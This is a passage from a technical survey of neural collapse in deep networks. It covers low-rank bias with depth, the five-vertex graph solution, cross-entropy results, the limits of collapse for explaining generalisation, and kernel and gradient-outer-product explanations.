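Without a bias, squared loss leads to orthogonal class means rather than a simplex. Deep neural collapse therefore means that in each layer all examples of a class have the same features, the class means are orthogonal and equally long, and each row of $W_l$ is either zero or parallel to a class mean. The features in every layer then have rank $K$, meaning that they span $K$ independent directions.

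### Early results: collapse in every layer

Tirer and Bruna took the first step by studying $L=2$. They proved that without the ReLU, both levels of features form orthogonal frames at the global minimum. This is more collapse than they saw in a ResNet18 trained on MNIST, where only the deepest features had the full structure and the scatter within classes shrank gradually with depth. With the ReLU, the two levels behaved differently from each other, much as in the ResNet18. But their proof for that case assumes that the ReLU leaves the nuclear norm of $W_1H_1$ unchanged at the optimum, an assumption they checked only numerically.

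Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, dropped the ReLU and allowed any number of layers. As in the plain model, squared loss gives a separate optimization problem for each singular value of the output, and with equal class sizes these problems are identical. Either all $K$ singular values are equal and nonzero, which gives collapse, or the whole solution is zero. The team then trained a ResNet18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR10 with heads of one to nine linear layers, and collapse appeared across the head.

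Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, proved the result with ReLUs at any depth, but only for two classes. If

$$n\lambda_H\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_L<\frac{(L-1)^{L-1}}{2^{L+1}L^{2L}},$$

every optimal solution is collapsed, apart from the geometry of $H_1$ and $W_1$. If the inequality is reversed, the optimum is zero. With three layers, 5,000 examples per class and equal penalties, the threshold is a penalty of about 0.016, far above ordinary weight decay.

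With two classes, each feature matrix has two singular values. The smallest squared norm of a weight matrix that turns features with singular values $s_1,s_2$ into features with singular values $s_1',s_2'$ is $(s_1'/s_1)^2+(s_2'/s_2)^2$. The loss therefore splits into two identical problems, one for each singular value, and each has a single non-zero solution. The two singular values are then equal in every layer, which makes the class means orthogonal.

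The same group tested whether a real network can supply the features that this solution needs. They trained a three-layer model with free features to full collapse, then froze the three layers and replaced the features with the output of an untrained ResNet20, which destroyed the collapse. When they trained the ResNet20 on two classes of CIFAR-10, it learned features that restored the collapse in all three layers.

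Two classes are a special case because their features need rank 2 in every layer after the first ReLU, and collapse already has rank 2. ReLU outputs are non-negative, so if they had rank 1, the features of one class would be a positive multiple of those of the other. Multiplying the input of a ReLU layer by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so no later layer could separate the classes. With more than two classes, the rank can drop below $K$.

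### Why many penalised layers favour low rank

Consider first a single number $s$ written as a product of $L$ factors, $s=a_1a_2\cdots a_L$. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

$$a_1^2+\dots+a_L^2\ \ge\ L\,s^{2/L},$$

with equality when all factors have the same size. For a matrix $X$ written as a product of $L$ matrices, the cheapest factorisation treats each singular value $s_i$ in this way. With a penalty $\lambda$ on every factor,

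$$\min_{W_{L-1}\cdots W_1H_1=X}\ \frac\lambda2\Big(\lVert H_1\rVert_F^2+\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\Big)=\frac{L\lambda}2\sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

The sum on the right is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent $2/L$. For $L=2$ it is the nuclear norm. As $L$ grows, $s_i^{2/L}$ tends to 1 for every non-zero $s_i$, so the sum tends to the rank of $X$.

A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same Frobenius norm as a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt2$. The sum $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$ over singular values $s_i$ is 2 for the first matrix at every $L$. For the second, it is 1.41 at $L=2$, 1.19 at $L=4$, and 1.07 at $L=10$, so with ten layers the second direction nearly doubles the penalty.

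This low-rank bias is present in the linear model of Dang and colleagues too, but there it cannot beat collapse. The label matrix has rank $K$, linear layers cannot raise the rank, and under squared loss a missing direction costs as much as any other. A ReLU changes this because it can raise the rank. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\ \sigma\ }\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

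turns a matrix of rank 1 into one of rank 2. A network can therefore keep its features at low rank through most of its layers and let the last ReLU restore the rank that the labels require.

### Ten classes on five vertices

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, found such a solution. For ten classes, it can be described using five points, called vertices, with an edge joining every pair. Each of the ten edges stands for a class, so class 12 is the edge between vertices 1 and 2. Two classes are neighbours if their edges share a vertex. The graph that joins neighbouring classes is strongly regular, meaning that every class has the same number of neighbours, and the number of neighbours two classes have in common depends only on whether they are neighbours themselves. Súkeník and colleagues named the solution after this property.

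The middle layers have one unit for each vertex, and class 12, for example, activates units 1 and 2 equally. These features have rank 5. None of them is negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and each layer passes the pattern on to the next.

The layer before the last ReLU has one unit for each edge. The unit for edge 12 gives weight $-\frac12$ to vertices 1 and 2 and $+\frac12$ to vertices 3, 4 and 5.

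| Class shown to unit 12 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 13, 14, 15, 23, 24, 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 34, 35, 45 | 1 | 1 |

Before the ReLU, the ten units are combinations of five vertex units, so the $10\times10$ matrix of classes and units still has rank 5. The ReLU only changes the diagonal entries from $-1$ to 0. This raises each eigenvalue by 1, from 2, $-3$ (four times) and 0 (five times) to 3, $-2$ (four times) and 1 (five times). None of the new eigenvalues is zero, so the rank is 10.

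The last layer can then fit the labels exactly. The score of class 12 is $\frac13$ of the summed outputs of units 12, 34, 35 and 45, minus $\frac16$ of the summed outputs of the other six. An example from class 12 activates units 34, 35 and 45, so it scores 1 for class 12 and 0 for every other class.

Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by the same number leaves the output unchanged. With equal penalties, the smallest total penalty is therefore proportional to the $(L+1)$-th root of the product of the squared norms of all $L+1$ matrices, so we can compare the penalty with that of collapse by comparing these products. For $L=4$ and an exact fit, the factors in each product are as follows.

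| Matrices | Collapse | Graph solution |
|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ and $W_1$ together | 100 | 95.2 |
| $W_2$ | 10 | 5 |
| $W_3$ | 10 | 12.5 |
| $W_4$ | 10 | 6.1 |
| Product | 100,000 | 36,400 |

The fifth root of the ratio is 0.82, so the graph solution fits the labels with an 18% smaller penalty. Most of the reduction comes from $W_4$ and from $W_2$, which has rank five instead of ten. The penalty on $W_3$, whose output goes into the last ReLU, is larger than under collapse.

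The last-layer features are far from a simplex. After centring, the cosine between two class means is $-0.43$ if the edges are disjoint and $0.05$ if they share a vertex, but in a simplex it is always $-0.11$. The NC3 measure is about 0.41, so NC3 fails along with NC2. NC1 still holds, and each training example lies on the mean of the class that the network predicts.

### When the graph solution wins

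Súkeník and colleagues proved that the graph solution has a lower loss than collapse if $K\ge6$ and $L\ge4$, or if $K\ge10$ and $L=3$, provided that each layer has at least $K$ units and every matrix is penalized. The next table repeats the calculation above for complete graphs on four, five and six vertices. It gives the penalty of the graph solution divided by that of collapse when both fit the labels exactly. This is also the ratio of their losses when the penalties are weak.

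| Classes | $L=3$ | $L=4$ | $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With six classes and three layers there is no middle layer in which a low rank could save enough, and collapse wins. Each further layer multiplies the product of squared norms by $r$ for the graph solution, where $r$ is the number of vertices, and by $K$ for collapse. Since $K=r(r-1)/2$, $r$ grows only like $\sqrt{2K}$. This leads to the general rate in the theorem,

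$$\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{graph}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{collapse}}}=O\!\left(K^{\frac{3-L}{2(L+1)}}\right),$$

as $K$ grows, if the loss of collapse stays below 0.499 (the zero solution has a loss of 0.5). The exponent is $-1/10$ for four layers and approaches $-1/2$ for very deep heads.

The theorem shows that collapse is not optimal but does not identify the optimum, and the graph solution may not be optimal either. In simulations, Súkeník and colleagues found solutions better than collapse for three or more classes when $L\ge4$, and for seven or more when $L=3$.

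### Why NC1 survives

Low rank conflicts with NC2 but not with NC1, because variation within a class can raise the rank of the features but never lower it. Súkeník and colleagues proved that every optimal solution satisfies NC1 in the last layer, for any depth and any number of classes.

Suppose an example of class $c$ has free features $h$, last-layer features $x$ and scores $z=W_Lx$. Multiplying $h$ by $t>0$ also multiplies $x$ and $z$ by $t$. At an optimum, $t=1$ minimizes the loss, so $\lVert z\rVert^2-z_c+N\lambda_H\lVert h\rVert^2=0$. Substituting this into the example's share of the loss gives $\frac1{2N}(1-z_c)$.

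Now suppose that two examples of the class have different last-layer features $x$ and $x'$. Their shares of the loss must be equal, because otherwise one could copy the better example over the worse one. Hence $z_c=z_c'$. Giving every example of the class the features $h$, or giving every one of them $h'$, must also be optimal with the same weights. The gradient with respect to $W_L$ vanishes in both cases, and subtracting the two equations gives

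$$(z-e_c)\,x^\top=(z'-e_c)\,x'^\top .$$

So $x'$ is a multiple of $x$, and $z'$ is the same multiple of $z$. Since $z_c=z_c'$, the factor is 1, and the two examples are identical.

The argument relies on the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, which are not followed by a ReLU. For the earlier layers, Súkeník and colleagues proved an approximate version using a smoothed ReLU: the distance between features of examples in the same class shrinks to zero as the smoothing vanishes. It is an open question whether NC1 is strictly optimal in all layers, though it appeared in all of their experiments.

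### What gradient descent finds

Súkeník and colleagues trained the model itself and then a ResNet20 with extra fully connected layers. All the experiments used ten classes, so collapse would give every layer rank 10.

| Setting | $L$ | Weight decay | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free features, 50 per class | 4 | 0.004 | 5 to 8 in the middle layers |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, penalty only on the head and its input | 4 | 0.005 (0.000005 on the input) | 5 to 6 |
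| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, weight decay on all parameters | 5 | 0.08 | 8 to 9 in the third layer |
| ResNet20, MNIST, weight decay on all parameters | 5 | 0.04 | 5 to 7 in the third layer |

With free features, the training loss ended below that of collapse and close to that of the graph solution. In a few of the ten runs, the inner products of the class means matched those of the graph solution exactly. Gradient descent also found this solution in some ResNet20 runs, including one on MNIST with ordinary weight decay on every parameter.

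The penalties in the last two rows are strong, however, at 160 and 80 times the 0.0005 that Tirer and Bruna used for their ResNet18. On CIFAR-10 the class means lost rank only when weight decay was high, while on MNIST low rank was easy to reach and collapse was hard. With free features, weaker weight decay led to higher rank and sometimes to full collapse.

Width had the opposite effect to weight decay. Narrow layers led to low-rank solutions, while wide layers usually led to collapse, which has a higher loss. Wider models therefore usually ended at a worse optimum, even though they can represent every solution of a narrower one. Súkeník and colleagues concluded that when training reaches deep collapse, it does so because of a bias in the optimisation procedure, not because collapse is globally optimal.

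### Cross-entropy and the persistence of collapse

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, asked whether low-rank bias also appears under cross-entropy and why collapse is common despite it. They used linear layers with the same penalty $\lambda$ on every matrix. Under cross-entropy, linear layers are enough for a low-rank solution to have a lower regularized loss than collapse, because the correct class's score only has to exceed the others, which doesn't require a full-rank output.

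Their proof compares two score matrices. In the collapsed one, the correct score leads every other score by $\alpha$. In the other, for an even number of classes, the classes form pairs, and each example scores $\alpha$ for its own class, $-\alpha$ for its partner and 0 for the rest. The paired scores give a slightly lower cross-entropy,

$$\log\big(1+(K-2)e^{-\alpha}+e^{-2\alpha}\big)<\log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-\alpha}\big).$$

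The collapsed matrix has $K-1$ singular values proportional to $\alpha$, and the paired one has $K/2$ singular values proportional to $2\alpha$. The product now has $L+1$ factors, so the exponent in the penalty is $2/(L+1)$. The paired scores therefore also have the smaller penalty if

$$\frac K2\,2^{2/(L+1)}<K-1 .$$

For $L=1$ the left side is $K$, so the condition always fails, which agrees with the theorems on the plain model. For $L=2$ it holds when $K\ge6$, and for $L=3$ when $K\ge4$. Garrod and Keating treat odd $K$ similarly and conclude that no collapsed solution is optimal if $K\ge6$ and $L=2$, or if $K\ge4$ and $L\ge3$.

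For four classes, the paired arrangement is the square that Ji and colleagues used as an example of a direction that gradient flow can get stuck on. At equal gaps, the tetrahedron's penalty is proportional to 3 with either one layer or three. The square's is proportional to 4 with one layer but 2.83 with three, so with three layers the square has the lower penalty.

Dang and colleagues had stated the opposite in an appendix, that under cross-entropy every global minimiser of the deep linear model is a simplex at any depth. The comparison above shows that their theorem is wrong, because both parts of the loss are lower for the paired scores.

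In very deep models, the optimal rank is very low. A score matrix of rank 2 can separate any number of classes, because points spread around a circle each have their largest inner product with themselves. Garrod and Keating proved that if the penalty shrinks faster than $1/L$, at most two singular values of the rescaled optimal scores remain significant as $L$ grows. The others are zero or decay at least exponentially in $L$. They also showed that collapse can fail to be optimal with ReLU layers, for example when $K\ge10$ and $L\ge5$, under a technical assumption about how the ReLU changes the average of the class means.

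Their explanation for the persistence of collapse concerns the loss surface, and it has three parts.

- Collapsed solutions have no downhill curvature. When the penalty is small, there are collapsed critical points whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Gradient descent can therefore stop at collapse even though it is not optimal, which could not happen in the plain model.
- Collapsed solutions become more numerous as the width $d$ grows. A solution of rank $r$ uses $r$ directions in each hidden layer, and rotating them gives equally good solutions. Garrod and Keating compared the dimensions of these families. The ratio of the collapsed family to one of rank $r$ starts below 1 and tends to $(K-1)/r$ as $d$ grows. For ten classes and rank 5, the limit is 1.8.
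- Neither kind of solution has a clear advantage in other respects. As the penalty tends to zero, the loss of both tends to zero, and measures of the curvature around them keep a fixed ratio.

In simulations with ten classes and two weight layers, the share of runs that ended in collapse rose with width and tended to rise as the penalty fell. Garrod and Keating acknowledge that the argument is only a heuristic. The dimension of a set of solutions does not determine how many starting points lead to it, and low-rank solutions still appeared at widths where the collapsed family was larger. Tests on real images confirmed the bias toward low-rank solutions. A ResNet-20 with a three-layer linear head, penalized only on the head and its input, ended with four significant singular values on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, compared with nine for collapse.

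### Depth without weight decay

Full collapse can be suboptimal even without weight decay, the penalty from which the low-rank bias was derived. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied gradient flow on the summed cross-entropy with linear layers and no weight decay. As in the plain model, the direction of the parameters approaches a first-order solution of the minimum-norm separation problem, whose objective is now the sum of the squared norms of all $L+1$ matrices. They proved that under the conditions of the 2024 theorem, collapse is only a local optimum of this problem, and other local optima exist.

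Full collapse stops being optimal because spreading each matrix's norm over more singular values makes the product of the matrices smaller. With one example per class, if every matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and $r$ equal singular values, each singular value is $1/\sqrt r$ and the product of all $L+1$ matrices has norm $r^{-L/2}$. For ten classes and three layers, this norm is 0.037 for collapse, where $r=9$, and 0.089 for the paired arrangement, where $r=5$. At equal norm, the simplex would have the larger minimum gap between the correct class's score and any other. But the pairs' larger norm more than compensates, giving them a minimum gap of 0.020 against 0.012 for the simplex. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading discrimination between classes for confidence.

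They also found that in the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement is a regular polygon with one corner per class, although only among score matrices that are positive semidefinite, satisfy NC1 and come from features of equal length. This polygon is the softmax code for two feature dimensions. Depth thus has the same effect as a narrow layer, even if the layers are wide. At finite depth, the evidence for this is empirical. In networks of depth 4 that converged to rank $r$, the margins closely matched those of a one-layer model with only $r$ feature dimensions.

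The paper also shows how low rank arises early in training. It extends the Hadamard initialisation, under which only the singular values of the scores change, to several layers. While these values $a_i$ are small, each follows approximately

$$a_i'=a_i^{2L/(L+1)} .$$

With one layer the exponent is 1, so all values grow at the same relative rate. With more layers it exceeds 1, and larger values grow at a faster relative rate. For example, if $L=3$ and two values start at 0.01 and 0.005, the second has reached only 0.019 when the first reaches 0.1, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 5.3. Garrod and colleagues proved that the collapsed direction is unstable until the sum of the $a_i$ exceeds $\frac{L-1}{L+1}(K-1)$. Above this threshold it is stable, but low-rank directions can be stable there too, so the outcome depends on the network's state at the end of the early phase.

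This also explains the effect of width better than counting solutions does. For small random Gaussian weights, they proved that the initial velocity of the scores tends to an exact simplex as the width grows. The singular values of a wide network therefore start out nearly equal, so the early phase has little inequality to amplify, and the network can pass the threshold while it is still close to collapse. The proof covers only the first instant of training, and the link to the final state rests on continuity and simulations.

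In a ResNet-20 with a fully connected ReLU head, the effective rank of the class scores at the end of training fell as the head became deeper and generally rose as it became wider. The drop with depth was larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With a single-layer head, the effective rank was about $K-1$, as in ordinary neural collapse. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with lower effective rank generally had lower test accuracy. Garrod and colleagues note that most of the networks in the 2020 experiments had residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and that VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse.

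## From 2022: does it matter that the model ignores the inputs?

Adding layers to the unconstrained-features model moves the free variables to an earlier layer, but the model still does not include the training images, and it predicts the same collapse for shuffled labels as for correct ones. It therefore cannot predict which datasets make collapse hard to reach, or whether a collapsed network does better on new images. Since 2022, several groups have measured effects that the model leaves out, and others have tried to add the inputs to it.

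### Networks that collapse on random labels

In 2021, Zhu and colleagues had already tested the model's implication that collapse does not depend on how labels relate to images. They gave every training image in CIFAR10 a random label, which a network can fit only by memorising. They then trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet18s of several widths, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001. Wider networks made fewer training errors and came closer to collapse, and large enough networks fitted every label.

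They also trained ResNet18 with the model's penalty on the features in place of weight decay on the lower layers. Both versions collapsed to a similar degree, and test accuracy on CIFAR10 was 77.92% with the feature penalty and 78.42% with ordinary weight decay.

These results support the model for networks wide enough to memorise their data, but the model does not predict how wide that is or how long training takes, which Graf and colleagues found grows with the share of random labels. The experiment also shows that collapse on the training set does not guarantee good predictions, because a network that has memorised random labels has collapsed but can do no better than chance on new examples.

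### Training images and new images

Papyan and colleagues had suggested that collapse helps a network generalise, since test accuracy usually rose while collapse progressed. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran objected that the evidence for collapse came from training images, while generalisation concerns new ones. They defined two versions of NC1 for new images. The strong version requires the features of each new image to converge to the point for its most probable class, while the weak version lets them converge to any one of the $K$ points. Both definitions require this convergence for training sets of every size.

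The strong version is unrealistic, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify as well as any classifier could. The weak version is possible but means little, because any trained network can be made to satisfy it without changing its predictions. Adding layers that turn the predicted class into a one-hot vector produces features that take only $K$ values.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each. They computed the ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ on both training and test images. The test ratio stayed well above zero in every case and was much larger than the training ratio. Even the training ratio did not always come close to zero on CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10.

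Hui and colleagues then trained ResNet18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR10 images and stopped each run at a loss of $10^{-6}$. With more images, the test ratio fell and the training ratio rose, so the networks that generalised best had collapsed least on their training data. These opposite trends depend partly on when training stops. They would disappear if training never ended, because Hui and colleagues expect every training ratio to reach zero in that case.

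Their other experiment tested transfer, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. They first trained networks to separate two broad groups: odd and even digits in MNIST (1,000 images), or objects and animals in CIFAR10 (20,000 images). They saved copies of each network during this training, then retrained each copy to recognise the original classes, using 500 other digits or 10,000 other photographs. Copies with more collapse on the first task were less accurate on the second.

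Complete collapse on new images would make this loss severe. If the network mapped every digit image to one of two points, no classifier using those features could exceed 20% accuracy on ten equally common digits, and the limit for the eight CIFAR10 classes in the experiment would be 25%. In practice, the features keep some of the finer distinctions, and retraining all the layers can recover others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of collapse from that of training time, because collapse deepens as a network trains longer on the broad groups.

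### What shallow networks can collapse

In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling asked when collapse remains optimal if a small network has to compute the features from its inputs. Their two-layer network turns a $p$-dimensional input $x$ into features $h(x)=\max(Vx,0)$ and applies a linear classifier. The loss includes penalties on the classifier and the features.

The best non-negative features have class means at right angles, which is possible only if no coordinate is positive in two class means. Each active unit must therefore respond to one class only, with the same output for all its examples. For every class $c$ this requires a vector $v$ such that

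$$\langle v,x\rangle=1 \text{ for all } x \text{ in class } c,\qquad \langle v,x\rangle\le0 \text{ for all other training inputs.}$$

These are $n$ equations and $(K-1)n$ inequalities in $p$ unknowns. The network's width does not appear in them, so adding units cannot help if no solution exists.

If the classes are not linearly separable, no such $v$ exists, so the network cannot collapse. Such a $v$ always exists if all $N$ inputs are linearly independent, which requires $p\ge N$. If $p<n$, there are more equations than unknowns, and typically no solution. CIFAR10 has 5,000 images per class with 3,072 numbers each, so a two-layer network of any width should not be able to collapse on them.

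Between these cases, the answer depends on noise. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre, and the centres are linearly independent. When the noise is small compared with the centres, $p$ needs to exceed $n$ only by a margin of order $K^2\log n$. For any amount of noise, collapse is optimal with high probability once $p$ is somewhat above $(K+1)n/2$. Roughly, the equations use up $n$ dimensions, and each inequality uses up half a dimension because random data satisfy it half the time. For two classes, the threshold is $1.5n$, which is about where solutions began to appear in numerical trials with $n=300$ and weak signal.

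A third layer removes the restriction on input dimension. If no two inputs are parallel and the first layer has random weights and enough units, its outputs are linearly independent. The next layer can then collapse them regardless of the labels, as the unconstrained-features model predicts. The required width grows like $N\log N$ times a factor that depends on the data. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, $N\log N$ alone is about 540,000.

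These theorems concern the lowest loss, which training may not reach. Hong and Ling trained two-layer networks on two Gaussian clouds with centres at distance 1 from the origin, for 100,000 epochs. With a noise level of 0.18 per coordinate, the NC1 measure fell below 0.0001 in all but the lowest-dimensional case. At noise levels of 0.8 or more, raising the input dimension barely changed this measure, even where a collapsed minimiser exists. Three-layer networks on 5,000 FashionMNIST images came closer to collapse as the first layer widened from 2,500 to 20,000 units, but the measures of NC2 and NC3 were still around 0.001. End-to-end proofs, which began in 2023, address whether gradient descent collapses a whole network.

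For two clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, Hong and Ling also bounded the test error of classifiers with two ReLU units and collapsed training features. When the noise is low, at least one such classifier has a test error of order $1/n^2$. When $p\ge 2n\log n$, collapse is possible at every noise level, but the test error of every such classifier has a lower bound that approaches 50% as the noise grows.

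That bound reflects the noise in the data more than any effect of collapse. Suppose $n=1{,}000$, $p=20{,}000$ and the noise standard deviation in each coordinate is twice the length of $\mu$. Ignoring a small correction term, the bound is about 31.3%, but even a classifier built from the exact $\mu$ would get 30.9% wrong. The theorem proves that collapse can coexist with poor predictions, but it gives little reason to think collapse causes them.

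### Keeping features near those of the layer below

One way to limit the freedom of the features is to tie them to given ones. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, by Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, adds a term to the squared-loss model:

$$\frac1{2N}\lVert WH-Y\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2K}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2N}\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\frac{\beta}{2N}\lVert H-H_0\rVert_F^2 .$$

The fixed matrix $H_0$ represents the features of an earlier layer. A large $\beta$ means that the layers in between can change these features only a little, and a ResNet's residual connections encourage such small changes.

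For large $\beta$, the best $H$ is close to the point reached by following gradient flow along the central path from $H_0$ for time $1/\beta$. Because NC1 improves along that path, the ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ is lower for $H$ than for $H_0$. Repeating this step for each new layer makes collapse deepen gradually, as it does in trained networks. The deep unconstrained-features model instead gives exact NC1 in every layer when full collapse is optimal.

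The perturbation analysis also gives the size of the change when $H_0$ is already nearly collapsed. Scatter within a class shrinks by the factor

$$1-\frac1\beta\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}}$$

in directions that the classifier uses, and by $1-\lambda_H/\beta$ in the others. With $\beta=100$ and both penalties at 0.1, scatter shrinks by 1% in the used directions and by 0.1% elsewhere. Doubling $\lambda_H$ raises these figures to 1.4% and 0.2%. Doubling $\lambda_W$ lowers the first to 0.7% and leaves the second alone. The penalty on the features should therefore matter more for NC1 than the penalty on the classifier.

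In a network, the nearest equivalent of $\lambda_H$ is weight decay on the layers below the classifier. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and either doubled or removed weight decay, in the classifier alone or only in the layers below it. Changing it in the lower layers shifted the NC1 and NC2 measures more, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. They also trained a fully connected network one layer at a time, keeping earlier layers frozen, and NC1 improved as they added layers, up to ten.

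The model explains why the data affect how far the features collapse, because messier features in one layer lead to messier features in the next. However, it takes $H_0$ as given, so it still doesn't include the images themselves.

### Kernels for infinitely wide networks

Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, started from the inputs instead. They used kernels, functions that give the inner product $Q(x,x')=\langle h(x),h(x')\rangle$ of two feature vectors directly from the inputs. For classes of equal size, the NC1 ratio needs nothing else:

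$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)}=\frac{Q_{\text{self}}-Q_{\text{same}}}{Q_{\text{same}}-Q_{\text{all}}} .$$

Here $Q_{\text{self}}$ is the average of $Q(x,x)$, $Q_{\text{same}}$ is the average over pairs from the same class, and $Q_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all pairs. The last two include each example paired with itself.

For infinitely wide two-layer networks, two such kernels have known formulas. One describes the random network before training. The other, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, and it describes training with small steps when the features hardly change. Since NC1 develops during training, one might expect the tangent kernel to show more of it than the first kernel.

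Kothapalli and Tirer proved that it does not in a simple case with ReLU units and no bias. The inputs are single numbers, with class means $a_1<0<a_2$ and standard deviations $s_1,s_2$ small enough that the classes have opposite signs. Each ReLU unit responds to only one sign. Both kernels therefore equal a constant times $xx'$ when $x$ and $x'$ have the same sign, and zero otherwise. The constants cancel in the ratio, which for large samples is

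$$\frac{2(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{a_1^2+a_2^2}.$$

With means of $\pm2$ and standard deviations of 0.5, this is 0.125, close to the 0.11 they measured. Their theorem has $(a_1-a_2)^2$ in the denominator, which would give 0.0625, the ratio for the raw inputs. So in this example the ReLU features are more scattered than the data. With the error function, which levels off for large inputs, the measured ratio was only about 0.008.

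In experiments with inputs of up to 128 dimensions, the tangent kernel again showed no more collapse than the random network. A theory that keeps the features nearly fixed therefore seems unable to explain NC1.

They next tried a kernel that Seroussi and colleagues had proposed for wide but finite networks. In this kernel, the covariance of the first layer's weights adapts to the data and labels. On well-separated classes, with enough examples and at least eight input dimensions, both this kernel and the trained network gave a lower ratio than the fixed kernels. On overlapping classes, the kernel matched the network reasonably well up to 32 dimensions, but at 64 and 128 the network's ratio was almost twice the kernel's. Solving the kernel's equations also takes manual tuning, and Kothapalli and Tirer note the lack of rigorous work on whether a solution exists and is unique.

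### A tangent kernel shaped by the labels

Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, worked with the tangent kernel of finite networks, which does change during training. Its values become larger for pairs of examples from the same class. They assumed an ideal version of this pattern. Recall that $J_iJ_j^\top$ measures how a change prompted by example $j$ moves the features of example $i$. The assumption is

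$$J_iJ_j^\top=\begin{cases}\kappa_d I & i=j,\\ \kappa_c I & i\ne j,\ \text{same class},\\ \kappa_n I & \text{different classes},\end{cases}\qquad \kappa_d>\kappa_c>\kappa_n\ge0,$$

with a similar pattern for the network's outputs. The unconstrained-features model is the limiting case $\kappa_d=1$, $\kappa_c=\kappa_n=0$.

Under squared loss, the errors then shrink at three speeds. For example, if the three values for the outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and there are ten classes of 100 examples, the error averaged over all examples decays at rate 140.5. Differences between the average errors of the classes decay at rate 40.5, and deviations of single examples' errors from their class average decay at rate 0.5. The network therefore fits the classes as groups long before it fits individual examples.

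A conserved quantity determines whether collapse follows. Let $\mu_{\text{single}}=\kappa_d-\kappa_c$ and $\mu_{\text{class}}=\mu_{\text{single}}+n(\kappa_c-\kappa_n)$, and let $D$ again hold the deviations of the features from their class means. If the features have zero mean, the matrix

$$E=\frac1nW^\top W-\frac1{\mu_{\text{class}}}MM^\top-\frac1{n\,\mu_{\text{single}}}DD^\top$$

stays constant. In the limiting case it is the familiar $W^\top W-HH^\top$, divided by $n$. Seleznova and colleagues proved that all four properties of collapse emerge if $E=0$. NC1 needs only that $E$ have no negative eigenvalues, because the classifier then uses every direction in which the features scatter and the loss removes that scatter.

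The experiments used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, with three kinds of initialisation and learning rates from 0.0001 to about 1.8. Most networks with high test accuracy collapsed, but some with comparable test accuracy and near-zero training error did not. Only the networks that collapsed had the alignment of weights and features that the theorem needs. This fits the theory, but NC1 and NC3 together already imply that alignment, so it is not independent evidence for the cause.

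The block pattern was more common than collapse, but it is only approximate, because kernel values within a block vary a good deal. Kothapalli and Tirer object that the theory remains disconnected from the data and does not explain why the pattern forms. Images affect the theory only through a few constants, which it takes as given.

### Gradients as a cause of deep collapse

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, proposed a mechanism that starts from the data and works through every layer. For a predictor $f$ with $K$ outputs, let $\nabla f(x)$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input. The average gradient outer product is

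$$A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ is large in input directions that change the prediction and small in directions that do not, so multiplying the data by $A^{1/2}$ suppresses variation that is irrelevant to the labels.

A linear predictor shows the effect most clearly. Suppose $f(x)=Bx$ fits every label exactly, so that $Bx_i=e_{y_i}$. Then $A=B^\top B$, and after multiplication by $A^{1/2}$ the inner product of two examples is

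$$x_i^\top B^\top B x_j=\langle e_{y_i},e_{y_j}\rangle ,$$

which is 1 for the same class and 0 otherwise. The data have collapsed to an orthogonal frame in one step.

Beaglehole and colleagues studied this in Deep Recursive Feature Machines, networks built without gradient descent on their weights. Each layer fits a kernel predictor to the labels, multiplies the data by $A^{1/2}$, then applies random weights and a nonlinear function. On CIFAR10 and MNIST, the features were close to a simplex after 18 layers. Multiplying by $A^{1/2}$ produced all the improvement in NC1, while the random weights and nonlinear function made NC1 slightly worse.

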